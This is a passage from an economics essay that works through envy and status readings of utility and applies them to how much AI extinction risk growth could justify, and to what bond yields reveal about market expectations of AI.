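Suppose a planner has decided to exclude envy. The planner still has to work out which part of the utility function is envy, and the function doesn't show this. Take

ln c − η ln C.

If the planner strikes out the second term, ln c remains. Doubling everyone's consumption is then worth ln 2, or 0.69, to each person, which is the private valuation. But the same function can also be written as

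(1 − η) ln c + η ln(c/C).

If the planner drops the second term here, (1 − η) ln c remains. At η = 0.5, doubling everyone's consumption is then worth 0.35, the same as it is to a planner who counts the comparison in full.

Both formulas give the same number for every combination of c and C, but they suggest different sources of satisfaction. In the first, the pain reading, people get the full benefit of their own goods and then suffer because of what others have. In the second, the status reading, when η = 0.5, half of what people enjoy about their goods is their standing relative to others. A planner who leaves out standing then also leaves out half of their reason for wanting the goods.

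The table shows the consequences in the economy where people choose how much to work, with η = 0.5.

| What the planner does | What remains of utility, before subtracting work | Value of doubling everyone's consumption | Best tax on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| counts everything | ln c − 0.5 ln C | 0.35 | 50 percent |
| excludes the pain of others' consumption | ln c | 0.69 | none |
| excludes standing | 0.5 ln c | 0.35 | 50 percent |

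The difference form can be split in the same way, since c − αC equals (1 − α)c + α(c − C), but under the pain reading the result depends on how the planner excludes pain. In the earlier example with γ = 2 and α = 0.5, one person alone would give up 80 minutes a day to double their consumption, and the planner values a doubling for everyone at 60 minutes. If a planner who excludes pain ignores only the rise in the benchmark and leaves it at its current level, the value is 80 minutes. If the planner removes the benchmark altogether, the value falls to 30 minutes, below both the private valuation and the planner's valuation with envy counted, because the benchmark had made people want more consumption. A planner who removes α(c − C) instead gets 60 minutes again.

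### Governments that don't respect the preference

The status reading explains a surprising result about taxes. In *Paternalism against Veblen*, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2018) compare a government that respects people's concern for relative consumption with a paternalist one that doesn't. Respecting the concern typically calls for higher marginal tax rates. Yet they find that the rules for the best marginal tax are often very similar for both governments, even though the paternalist one ignores the harm to others.

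Suppose an extra $100 of spending gives someone $50 worth of use and $50 worth of standing, while others lose $50 worth of standing in total. The government that respects the preference for standing counts the others' loss as an externality and sets a tax of 50 percent. The paternalist government ignores both the others' loss and the spender's gain in standing, so it thinks the spender overvalues the purchase by $50. It sets the same tax to correct what it regards as a mistake.

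In a 2017 version of the paper, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman state that the rules are identical when people compare themselves with the average and care equally strongly about the comparison, and the government can redistribute without distorting anyone's choices. To see why equal concern matters, suppose standing makes up 20 percent of the benefit of spending for half the population and 60 percent for the other half. Anyone's spending raises the average by the same amount, so the government that respects the preference taxes everyone at 40 percent. The paternalist taxes one half at 20 percent and the other at 60 percent, since that is how much each half overvalues spending. According to the 2014 version, the rules are also identical if people compare themselves only with their own type. Each half would then harm only itself, and both governments would tax the halves at 20 and 60 percent.

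The two governments can also disagree when people compare themselves with foreigners, and the one that excludes comparisons can then value growth less. *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner, 2023) finds that a national government that counts comparisons corrects only the harm its own residents do to one another. If η = 0.5 and domestic consumption makes up 60 percent of the benchmark, that harm is 30 percent of the private benefit. Growth in that country alone is then worth 70 percent of its private valuation to a government that counts comparisons, but only 50 percent to one that excludes them.

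These results depend on the status reading, so they don't show that the moral question is unimportant. The governments that Aronsson and his coauthors call paternalist or non-welfarist disregard both people's gains from being ahead and their losses from being behind. A government that disregarded only the losses, and counted everything people got from their own purchases, would have no reason to tax those purchases in the logarithmic example.

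If people envy better lives instead of larger purchases, as Courty and Engineer propose, identical people should trade consumption against leisure in the same way whether or not the planner counts envy.

### What could decide between the readings

Choices and satisfaction scores that depend only on c and C cannot distinguish the pain reading from the status reading, because the two formulas are equal. Evidence would have to come from situations where the comparison weakens or disappears. Suppose people in the logarithmic economy stopped knowing or caring what others consumed. On the pain reading, they would keep working and consuming one unit, because they would value their own goods as much as before. On the status reading with η = 0.5, they would cut both to half a unit, because status had been half of their reward.

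Natural variation might help us tell which reading is closer to the truth. Aronsson and colleagues cite a European survey in which people without internet access attached less importance to income comparisons. If such people also worked less for the same wage, that would support the status reading. But they also differ from others in age, income and much else, so a convincing test would need to be closer to an experiment.

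Researchers can also check whether a comparison involves feelings at all. They can test whether more spending on houses leads to more good schools or only to higher prices, and whether people in richer places need more money to do the same things. Where people do need more money, a planner has no reason to exclude the effect, even if Harsanyi was right about envy.

The planner must still judge which feelings are antisocial. Harsanyi's list includes envy but not the pleasure of being ahead. A planner might exclude that pleasure too, because it depends on others having less, or might consider it harmless pride. Harsanyi acknowledged that the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had earlier distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, had offered no clear criterion for telling them apart.

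In practice, η probably combines several things. Suppose that, of a total of 0.5, 0.1 is pain at what others have, 0.2 is pleasure in being ahead, and 0.2 reflects goods like places at good schools. The utility function is then

0.6 ln c + 0.2 ln(c/C) + 0.2 ln(c/C) − 0.1 ln C,

where the two middle terms stand for pleasure in being ahead and for school places. A planner who counts everything values a doubling for everyone at 50 percent of the private valuation. One who excludes both the pain and the pleasure values it at 60 percent. In this logarithmic case, only the pain comes back as extra value when the planner excludes it, because general growth gives people neither better standing nor more places at good schools.

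## How much extinction risk AI-driven growth could justify

Growth raises consumption, but people benefit less from the increase when they judge their consumption by comparison. Extinction is a total loss whether or not they compare. A planner who accounts for comparison should therefore usually accept less extinction risk in return for growth. The reduction can be anything from trivial to complete, and in some plausible cases the planner instead accepts more risk than a calculation without comparison suggests.

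### Growth with a yearly chance of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a society should run an AI technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. (The journal version is *The AI Dilemma* (2024).) While the technology runs, consumption grows at a rate g and humanity faces a risk of extinction δ each year. When society switches it off, both stop. To keep the arithmetic simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. After T years' worth of use, people survive with probability e^(−δT) and consume e^(gT) times as much as today forever after. The planner chooses T to maximise

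e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)),

where death counts as zero. The number of people and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice.

Another year of AI costs a fraction δ of everyone's remaining life and adds a fraction g to everyone's consumption. To compare the two, let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v = u / (u_c × c).

The planner keeps the technology running as long as v is less than g/δ. Jones starts from v = 6, because a $10 million value of life spread over 40 remaining years is $250,000 a year, about six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes. He assumes that g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, so society should run AI until v reaches 10, when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

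How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility, v equals 6 + ln c, where c is 1 today. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, a 55-fold rise in consumption. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today. Society then stops after 4.5 years and accepts a total risk of 4 percent. With γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years and accepts a total risk of 2 percent.

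The large drop between γ = 1 and γ = 2 occurs because utility has a ceiling at γ = 2 but not at γ = 1, where it is logarithmic. At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited consumption would raise it by only a sixth.

The results also depend heavily on δ, the annual risk. If δ is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/δ is 5, which is less than 6, and society should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones describes both values of δ as made up for illustration. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow, he adds that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

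The model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower every figure in this section. The model also implies that poorer people would take more risk. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their yearly consumption, and would want to run AI even at a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction.

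### Adding other people's consumption

No published model appears to combine external habits with extinction risk. The closest work is on climate change. *Positional goods, climate change and the social returns to investment* (Davis and Skott, 2011) argues that standard climate models overestimate the social return to conventional investment, and recommend too little spending on preventing climate change, because they ignore that people compare their consumption with other people's. The figures below that include this comparison are new calculations, which add a benchmark to Jones's equations and keep his other numbers unless stated.

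Take the ratio form with a current benchmark and logarithmic utility:

u = 6 + ln c − η ln C.

The constant is still 6 because the evidence on the value of life comes from individuals who pay for their own safety while C stays the same. When everyone's consumption rises together, utility is 6 + (1 − η) ln C. Growth of g now adds only (1 − η)g, while the loss from extinction is as large as before. The planner therefore stops when

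[6 + (1 − η) ln C] / (1 − η) = g/δ.

With g/δ = 10, this gives ln C = 10 − 6/(1 − η). Raising η from 0 to 0.2 lowers ln C from 4 to 2.5, so society runs AI for 25 years, consumption rises 12-fold and the total extinction risk is 22 percent.

The first step from today's consumption is worthwhile only if

(1 − η) × g/δ > 6.

At g/δ = 10, this requires η to be below 0.4, and above that weight the planner never starts. The threshold is the same for every curvature and for both forms of utility because it depends only on the value of a very small gain from today's level, which is 1 − η or 1 − α times the gain's private value.

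| Weight, η or α | Years, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Years, γ = 2, ratio form | Years, γ = 2, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 33 percent | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 28 percent | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 22 percent | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 13 percent | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 1, the two forms give the same results because α affects the planner's choice exactly as η does. At γ = 2, each year adds about 1 percent, so the total risk in percent almost equals the number of years.

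Within the plausible range for the weight on comparison, 0.2 to 0.5, some values lead a planner to run AI for 25 years and others to refuse to start. But the sharp cutoff depends as much on the assumed 10 percent growth and 1 percent risk as on comparison. With growth at 10 percent, the highest yearly risk at which a planner would start is 1.67 percent without comparison, 1.33 percent at a weight of 0.2 and 0.83 percent at 0.5. Nobody knows the risk from AI accurately enough to tell these thresholds apart.

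The results also depend on the value of life. If economists estimated the $10 million from pre-tax wages, and workers keep 70 percent of each extra dollar, Jones's figure of 6 should be 4.2. With that value and logarithmic utility, the best run would be 58 years without comparison and 16 years at η = 0.5. The planner would refuse to start only if η were above 0.58.

With logarithmic utility, a planner who doesn't count envy would go back to 40 years if they exclude only the pain of others' consumption, but one who excludes the pleasure of relative standing would get the same answer as a planner who counts comparison in full.

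### One gamble on a fixed gain

The stopping rule lets a society take a little growth for a little risk. AI might instead present a single choice, in which consumption rises by a factor G if all goes well and everyone dies if it doesn't. The acceptable risk p is then the one at which the gamble is exactly as good as staying put:

p = B / (V + B).

V is the planner's value of a year of life today, which is 6/(1 − η) or 6/(1 − α), and B is the planner's value of the gain for one year. Both are in years of today's consumption, as the planner values it. With logarithmic utility, B equals ln G. Otherwise

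B = (1 − G^(1−κ)) / (κ − 1),

where κ is the curvature for changes that everyone shares. This is γ in the difference form and γ + η(1 − γ) in the ratio form.

The table gives the acceptable risk for a 55-fold gain, in percent.

| Form of utility | No comparison | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, either form | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| γ = 2, ratio form | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| γ = 2, difference form | 14 | 12 | 8 |

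With logarithmic utility, a planner at a weight of 0.5 would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction for a 55-fold gain in consumption. The same planner would not start the gradual run, because it takes 40 years to raise consumption 55-fold and carries a total extinction risk of 33 percent, which is more than the gain justifies.

At γ = 2, comparison lowers the acceptable risk much more in the difference form of utility than in the ratio form. In both forms, a comparison weight of 0.5 doubles V from 6 to 12, because the planner values consumption half as much. In the ratio form, it also lowers the shared curvature from 2 to 1.5. Consumption loses its value more slowly as everyone gets richer, so B rises from 0.98 to 1.73, which nearly offsets the rise in V. In the difference form, the shared curvature is still 2, so B stays at 0.98 and the acceptable risk falls by almost half.

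If consumption could rise without limit, the cancellation in the ratio form would be exact. B would approach 1/(κ − 1), which is 1 without comparison and 2 at η = 0.5, so it would double just as V does. The acceptable risk would be 14.3 percent for any η below 1, because comparison slows the rise in utility towards its upper limit but doesn't lower that limit or stop anyone from reaching it.

In the difference form, unlimited consumption justifies a risk of only 7.7 percent at α = 0.5, and a person who got rich alone would accept no more risk than the planner would. Someone who compares in this way has a local curvature of 4 for changes in their own consumption, so they are already closer to the ceiling than their value of life and a curvature of 2 would suggest. The remaining gap is between people who compare and the people in Jones's model, who have a curvature of 2 for all changes, rather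 than between what one person would accept and what everyone together should.

Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so unlimited consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction at every η below 1. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists use a γ above 1.

All these figures assume that everyone's consumption rises by the same proportion. If average consumption instead rises tenfold while one person's triples, then with logarithmic utility and η = 0.5 that person ends up slightly worse off, since ln 3 is 1.10 and half of ln 10 is 1.15. They would accept no extinction risk for such growth, whereas they would accept a 15 percent risk for the same tripling if they didn't compare themselves with others. If the gains from AI are very uneven, comparison can therefore matter more than any entry in the table suggests, and an average of people's acceptable risks would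 not show that some of them lose even if AI is perfectly safe.

### When comparison raises the acceptable risk

The calculations so far take γ as known, but economists have to infer it from behaviour. In the difference form, private gambles identify γ/(1 − α), not γ.

If measured risk aversion is 2, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of 14 percent for a 55-fold gain. But measured risk aversion would also be 2 if γ were 1 and α were 0.5. In that case V is 12 and B is ln 55, or 4.0, so the planner accepts a risk of 4.0/16.0, or 25 percent. As in the earlier example of private gambles, the standard calculation overvalues the next unit of consumption but makes the value of further units fall too quickly, and for large gains the second error is bigger.

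The table shows acceptable risks in percent for gains of different sizes. The last column shows the risks if the economist learns that α is 0.5 and doubles the value of life but leaves the curvature at 2.

| Rise in consumption | Standard calculation | Planner, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 | Value of life corrected, curvature not |
|---|---|---|---|
| twofold | 7.7 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| fivefold | 11.8 | 11.8 | 6.3 |
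| tenfold | 13.0 | 16.1 | 7.0 |
| 55-fold | 14.1 | 25.0 | 7.6 |

The two full calculations give the same acceptable risk when ln G = 2(1 − 1/G), at a gain of just under fivefold. The planner accepts less risk than the standard calculation allows for smaller gains, and more for larger ones. With a weaker comparison of α = 0.2, a measured risk aversion of 2 implies γ = 1.6. The planner then accepts a 17 percent risk for the 55-fold gain, and the two calculations give the same result at about a fourfold gain. For the tenfold and 55-fold gains, the partial correction moves the acceptable risk in the wrong direction.

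It is unclear whether AI would raise consumption more than fivefold. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) simulates one future in which automation continues as in the past and another in which Moore's law, the rapid and steady improvement seen in computer chips, applies to every task. The charts mark income per person at 1.04, 1.15 and 1.38 times the initial trend in the first future, and at 1.5, 3.2 and 23.5 times in the second. The fivefold crossing point lies within the second range, so even someone certain that Moore's law would apply to every task could not tell from these figures whether comparison raises or lowers the acceptable risk.

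The reversal depends on both the form of utility and how economists measured risk aversion. In the ratio form, a risk aversion of 2 measured from private gambles gives the acceptable risk of 13 percent calculated earlier. If the 2 measures aversion to risks that everyone shares, the planner would accept 8 percent in either form. For a 55-fold gain, a weight of 0.5 and a measured risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk can therefore be 8, 13 or 25 percent.

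The reversal also doesn't apply to the gradual run. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the planner values a year of life at 12 years of consumption. This exceeds g/δ, so the planner would not run AI at all. Under the standard calculation with a curvature of 2, the best choice is to run it for 4.5 years. People who would take a fairly large risk for a very large gain all at once can still reject a small risk for a small gain.

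### Habits that people foresee

Growth can also add little to people's lives because they get used to it. If they foresee this, Jones's results for logarithmic utility do not change.

Suppose the benchmark is a person's own consumption in the previous year, so that utility is

u_t = ū + ln c_t − η ln c_(t−1),

where ū is a constant that makes life better than death. Each year's consumption also sets the next year's benchmark, so if today's consumption equals 1, lifetime utility is the sum over all years of

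β^t × [ū + (1 − ηβ) ln c_t].

A person who understands this gets a net benefit of only 1 − ηβ from one more unit of consumption, and is correspondingly willing to give up more consumption for safety. If such people are observed to value a year of life at six years of consumption, ū can't be 6. It has to be 6(1 − ηβ). The expression in brackets then becomes

(1 − ηβ) × (6 + ln c_t),

which is the utility in Jones's model multiplied by a constant. Multiplying all utilities by the same number doesn't change which gambles are worth taking. The planner still runs AI for 40 years and accepts a risk of 33 percent, or 40 percent for the single 55-fold gain, whether η is 0.1 or 0.9.

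With an external habit, people pay for safety as though another unit of consumption were worth its full private benefit, so ū is 6. The planner's expression is then 6 + (1 − ηβ) ln c_t. At η = 0.5 and β = 0.97, the planner would accept a 26 percent extinction risk for the 55-fold gain, about the same as with a current benchmark.

The result for internal habits assumes that people foresee their own adaptation. Suppose they overlook 45 percent of it, as in the earlier example of projection bias, and η is 0.5. They then value a unit of consumption at 0.725 of today's enjoyment, when its true worth is 0.5. (This ignores the slight discounting over one year.) A year of life is therefore worth 8.7 years of consumption to them instead of 6, and the best run falls from 40 years to 13, which carries a total risk of 12 percent.

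Internal habits can matter at higher curvature. In the ratio form with γ = 2 and η = 0.5, the curvature for lasting changes is only 1.5. Without the first year of adjustment, the acceptable risk for a 55-fold gain is 22 percent, compared with 14 percent in the standard calculation. An economist who measured curvature from people's responses to lasting changes would find 1.5 and need no correction.

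### Ordinary growth as the alternative

Without AI, consumption would probably still grow. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, spreads the risk over time and lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year whenever AI is off. In one of his cases, this growth shortens the optimal time to run AI from 37 years to 15. In another, society no longer turns AI on at all. The effect is smaller when AI brings faster growth, since 2 percent is then a poorer substitute.

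Jones also has a second model, in which AI poses a single risk at the moment society adopts it and growth follows gradually. Consumption grows by 10 percent a year with AI and 2 percent without it. People discount the future by 1 percent a year, net of births, and 1 percent of them die each year, which makes a combined rate r of 2 percent. At γ = 2, expected lifetime utility is

7/r − 1/(r + g).

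Without AI this is 350 − 25 = 325, and with AI it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. Society should adopt AI if the extinction risk is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. At γ = 3 the cutoff is 1.9 percent. An AI that delivered unlimited consumption at once would raise the cutoff only to 7.1 percent at γ = 2 and 2.6 percent at γ = 3.

Adding a benchmark to this formula replaces g with (1 − η)g in the ratio form and 7 with 6/(1 − α) + 1 in the difference form. With a weight of 0.5 on the benchmark, the cutoff rises from 4.9 percent to 5.7 percent in the ratio form but falls to 2.6 percent in the difference form.

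In the ratio form, comparison therefore raises the acceptable risk here, even without any mismeasurement, because it reduces the value of ordinary growth as well as AI-driven growth. At 2 percent growth a year, people who don't compare would approach the ceiling on utility without AI, leaving little for AI to add. People who compare in the ratio form approach it at half the pace, so faster growth can benefit them more. With unlimited consumption, everyone reaches the ceiling with AI, but people who compare would be further from it without AI, so the cutoff rises from 7.1 to 9.5 percent.

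### Longer lives

AI could also help people live longer. Jones supposes that it halves mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10 percent growth, the cutoff then rises from 4.9 to 29.0 percent at γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent at γ = 3. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, and that its value isn't limited by any ceiling on the benefits of consumption.

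Comparing consumption with a benchmark doesn't reduce the benefit of lower mortality either. If consumption were constant, the value of a life would be u/r, where u is utility per year and r is the discount rate including mortality. Halving mortality lowers r from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes every life worth a third more, so a 25 percent extinction risk would cancel the gain. The benchmark, the curvature of utility and the value of life don't affect this break-even risk, because u is the same with and without the reduction in mortality and cancels out.

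The next table shows the cutoffs, in percent, when consumption grows. In the last column, AI halves mortality but leaves growth at 2 percent, which isolates the effect of longer lives.

| Form of utility | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, mortality halved | 2 percent growth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, no comparison | 36 | 59 | 28 |
| γ = 1, weight 0.5 | 24 | 48 | 27 |
| γ = 2, no comparison | 4.9 | 29.0 | 25.8 |
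| γ = 2, ratio form, η = 0.5 | 5.7 | 29.8 | 25.8 |
| γ = 2, difference form, α = 0.5 | 2.6 | 27.2 | 25.4 |

(Jones uses γ = 1.01 instead of 1 and gets 35 and 57 percent in the first row.) At γ = 2, almost all of the acceptable risk in the middle column comes from longer lives, so how strongly people compare their consumption would matter little to a planner who believed that AI would halve mortality.

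A lower discount rate strengthens this conclusion. Jones considers one so low that the combined rate r is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with halved mortality. At γ = 2, an AI that brings unlimited consumption but does not lengthen lives then justifies an extinction risk of at most 3.1 percent, because so much of the future is at stake. If the AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91 percent, and it stays there with a weight of 0.5 on either form of comparison. A figure this high is reason to be suspicious of the assumptions, since it depends on treating the halved mortality as permanent and on dividing by a rate close to zero.

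In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes longer lives the main reason to develop AI far more capable than humans. He counts only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching such an AI immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If the AI added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

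Comparison does not affect either figure, because both depend only on the number of years. It has a small effect if consumption also rises. With logarithmic utility and a tenfold rise in consumption, the break-even risk for 20 extra years is 52 percent without comparison and 44 percent at η = 0.5. For 1,400 years, it is 98 percent in both cases.

Discounting makes a much larger difference. With a constant risk of death before and after the launch, discounting at 3 percent a year lowers the break-even risk from 97 percent to 44 percent, because most of the added centuries lie far in the future. Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait for AI to become safer, and for many combinations of risk and progress he finds that a wait of a few years is best. He does not treat a risk below the break-even level as reason enough to launch at once.

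All this assumes that people don't judge their lifespan against other people's. If living to 100 felt like dying young in a society where most people lived to 200, part of the gain from longer lives would disappear. But the survey evidence on car safety suggests that people compare themselves with others less on protection from death than on income.

### Waiting for a safer technology

An acceptable risk is the most that a gain is worth if the only alternative is never to have it. If waiting makes AI safer, a planner may want to wait even when the risk is well below that limit. For a single gamble with a gain that lasts forever, suppose the risk today is q, the acceptable risk is p and people discount the future at a rate ρ. Waiting a year costs them a year of the improvement they could expect from going ahead, while a lower risk benefits them in every later year. Waiting is worthwhile if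 it reduces the risk by more than about

ρ × (p − q).

With a 55-fold gain, logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 2 percent and a current risk of 10 percent, p is 40 percent without comparison, and a year's delay has to cut the risk by 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. With a comparison weight of 0.5, p is 25 percent and a cut of 0.3 points is enough. Comparison makes a delay easier to justify because people lose less by going without the extra consumption for a year. If AI would also save lives, people would lose more from a delay, and comparison would not reduce that part of the loss.

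Houlden studies a six-month pause when AI would bring 30 percent growth at a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent. The pause reduces the yearly risk by 5 or 10 percent of its initial value. It lowers welfare in most of his cases, and raises it only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. He doesn't include comparison, which would reduce the welfare lost by delaying growth in the logarithmic case.

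Other papers disagree about whether growth and safety conflict. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption in an economy that AI runs. Continued growth then keeps raising the risk, which gives a planner a reason to restrain it even if people don't compare their consumption with others'. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that much of this literature assumes stagnation carries no risk. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress can reduce the total risk, because protective technologies arrive sooner and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. The growth rate that minimises risk is then typically positive and may be high. Up to that rate, a planner would want growth even if comparison with others made the extra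 consumption worthless.

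## What markets reveal about the risks of AI

Investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI each year, while some of the scientists who work on it warn that it could kill everyone. Markets haven't necessarily accepted that risk. Bond prices can show what investors expect, but not what risk they would choose, because nobody can change the world's extinction risk by buying or selling a bond. Someone who wants to ban AI and someone who can't wait for it will pay the same price for a bond if they expect the same future and value money in it equally.

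### Why growth and extinction both raise interest rates

People save less if they expect to be much richer later, and also if they expect to be dead. In both cases lenders become scarcer and real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to look for signs that investors expect AI to transform the economy. With ρ as the rate at which people discount the future, δ as the yearly risk of extinction and g as the growth of consumption, the real interest rate is roughly

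r = ρ + δ + γg.

In their example, γ is 1 and ρ is 1 percent. Growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Ten percentage points of yearly extinction risk would raise the rate as much as ten points of growth, so we can't tell from a high rate alone whether investors expect growth or extinction risk.

At the end of March 2026, Halperin said in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent. That was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He concludes that markets don't confidently expect growth of 30 percent in the next few decades.

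A smaller probability would be hard to detect in bond yields. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth almost nothing to its owner if everyone is dead by then, or so rich that money hardly matters. If investors put the chance of either outcome at 10 percent, the bond's price falls by 10 percent, but its yield rises by only 0.35 percentage points a year. A 50 percent chance adds only 2.3 points. Other forces can easily hide a change of a few tenths of a point. For example, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve governor Stephen Miran thought recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was strongly pushing down the natural rate, the real interest rate consistent with a stable economy.

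Share prices are even harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless. Rapid growth would raise profits, but also the interest rate at which investors discount them. If profits grow as fast as consumption and δ is zero, a share is worth 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g) times its yearly payout. With ρ at 2 percent and γ at 2, a rise in the growth rate g from 2 to 10 percent cuts this multiple from 25 to about 8. If γ is 1, growth doesn't affect the multiple. Chow and colleagues add that the company that builds transformative AI might not trade on the stock market, might have promised to give away its largest profits, or might lose them to a government that nationalises it.

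### Bond yields when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

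Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. The fall in yields came mainly around the 17. They compared this fall with yield movements around thousands of sets of random dates. A movement that extreme would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time over the 15 trading days before and after a release, and 4 percent of the time over 30 days on each side. But the result is not very robust, because dropping certain pairs or trios of releases makes it statistically insignificant.

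Yields fell after AI releases, but they should have risen if good news about AI meant faster growth or more danger. In a standard model with a curvature of 2, the fall implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures large enough to look for other explanations. A lower chance of extreme outcomes also can't fully explain the market reaction, because it would raise the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds by the same proportion, and their relative prices changed.

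One alternative is that the gains from AI go to people who own shares, while others buy the bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca. In the paper's model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Another alternative is that growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, as Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default. The effect on yields may also depend on the type of AI model. Andrews and Farboodi report that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found falling yields around models that companies keep private, but rising yields around models that anyone can download.

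### How comparison changes the reading

How much people compare themselves with others affects how strongly interest rates respond to growth. Chow and colleagues mention an extreme case in which people care only about the difference between their own consumption and the average. Growth that everyone shares then leaves marginal utility unchanged, so it doesn't affect interest rates, while extinction risk still raises them. The next table applies the same reasoning to the forms of utility used earlier, with current average consumption as the benchmark.

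| What people care about | Rise in the interest rate per point of shared growth | Does shared growth make people better off? |
|---|---|---|
| own consumption only, γ = 2 | 2 points | yes |
| difference form, γ = 2, α = 0.5 | 2 points | yes |
| ratio form, γ = 2, η = 0.5 | 1.5 points | yes |
| ratio form, γ = 2, η = 1 | 1 point | no |
| only the difference c − C | 0 | no |

In the row with η = 1, shared growth is worthless to people, yet the prospect of 30 percent growth would still raise interest rates sharply because each person would want to borrow against a richer future. A jump in real rates would therefore be evidence that investors expected growth (or extinction), but not that growth would make everyone better off, since bond prices, like ordinary purchases, can show little sign of jealousy.

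Interest rates do carry information about κ, the curvature for changes that everyone shares (the middle column of the table). The planner needs κ because the acceptable extinction risk depends heavily on it. Chow and colleagues compared changes in real interest rates with changes in professional growth forecasts across many countries. On average, an extra percentage point of expected growth went with a rise of about half a percentage point in the real interest rate.

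Taken literally, a κ of 0.5 means that utility has no ceiling. For a 55-fold rise in consumption, a planner would then accept a 68 percent risk of extinction if utility involves no comparison, and 52 percent under the difference form with α = 0.5. At a curvature of 2, the figures are 14 and 8 percent. But the estimate of 0.5 is probably too low. Errors in measuring expected growth make its effect on interest rates look smaller, and savers' ability to lend abroad weakens the link between a country's growth and its interest rate. Chow and colleagues put little weight on the exact number.

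Comparison with others could also help explain why yields fell on good news about AI. Suppose bond buyers expect others to get richer while their own consumption stays the same. In the ratio form with γ = 2 and η = 0.5, each extra percentage point of growth in other people's consumption makes bond buyers want more consumption later, which lowers the interest rate they require by half a point. A 0.1-point fall in yields, which would imply slower growth in the standard model, could then mean that they expect everyone else's consumption to grow 0.2 points faster. This is only one possible explanation, because interest rates also fall in Maresca's model, which doesn't include comparison.

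### What developers leave out

Unlike bondholders, AI developers influence how much risk the world runs, and they are spending as if they expect rapid growth. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that, and these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match the spending.

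A firm that invests for profit, however, counts only a tiny part of the harm that extinction would do. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion could launch a product that carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. The risk lowers the firm's value by $10 billion, because shareholders could lose their shares. At $10 million per life, 330 million Americans would together pay $33 trillion to avoid the same risk. That is 3,300 times as much, without counting the rest of the world. If the firm had 10,000 managers and staff, including their lives would add only $1 billion to its cost.

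The firm also doesn't capture all of the benefit, since customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. But even if its profit were only 2 percent of the total benefit, the firm would still count a much larger share of the benefit than of the harm, of which it would count less than one three-thousandth.

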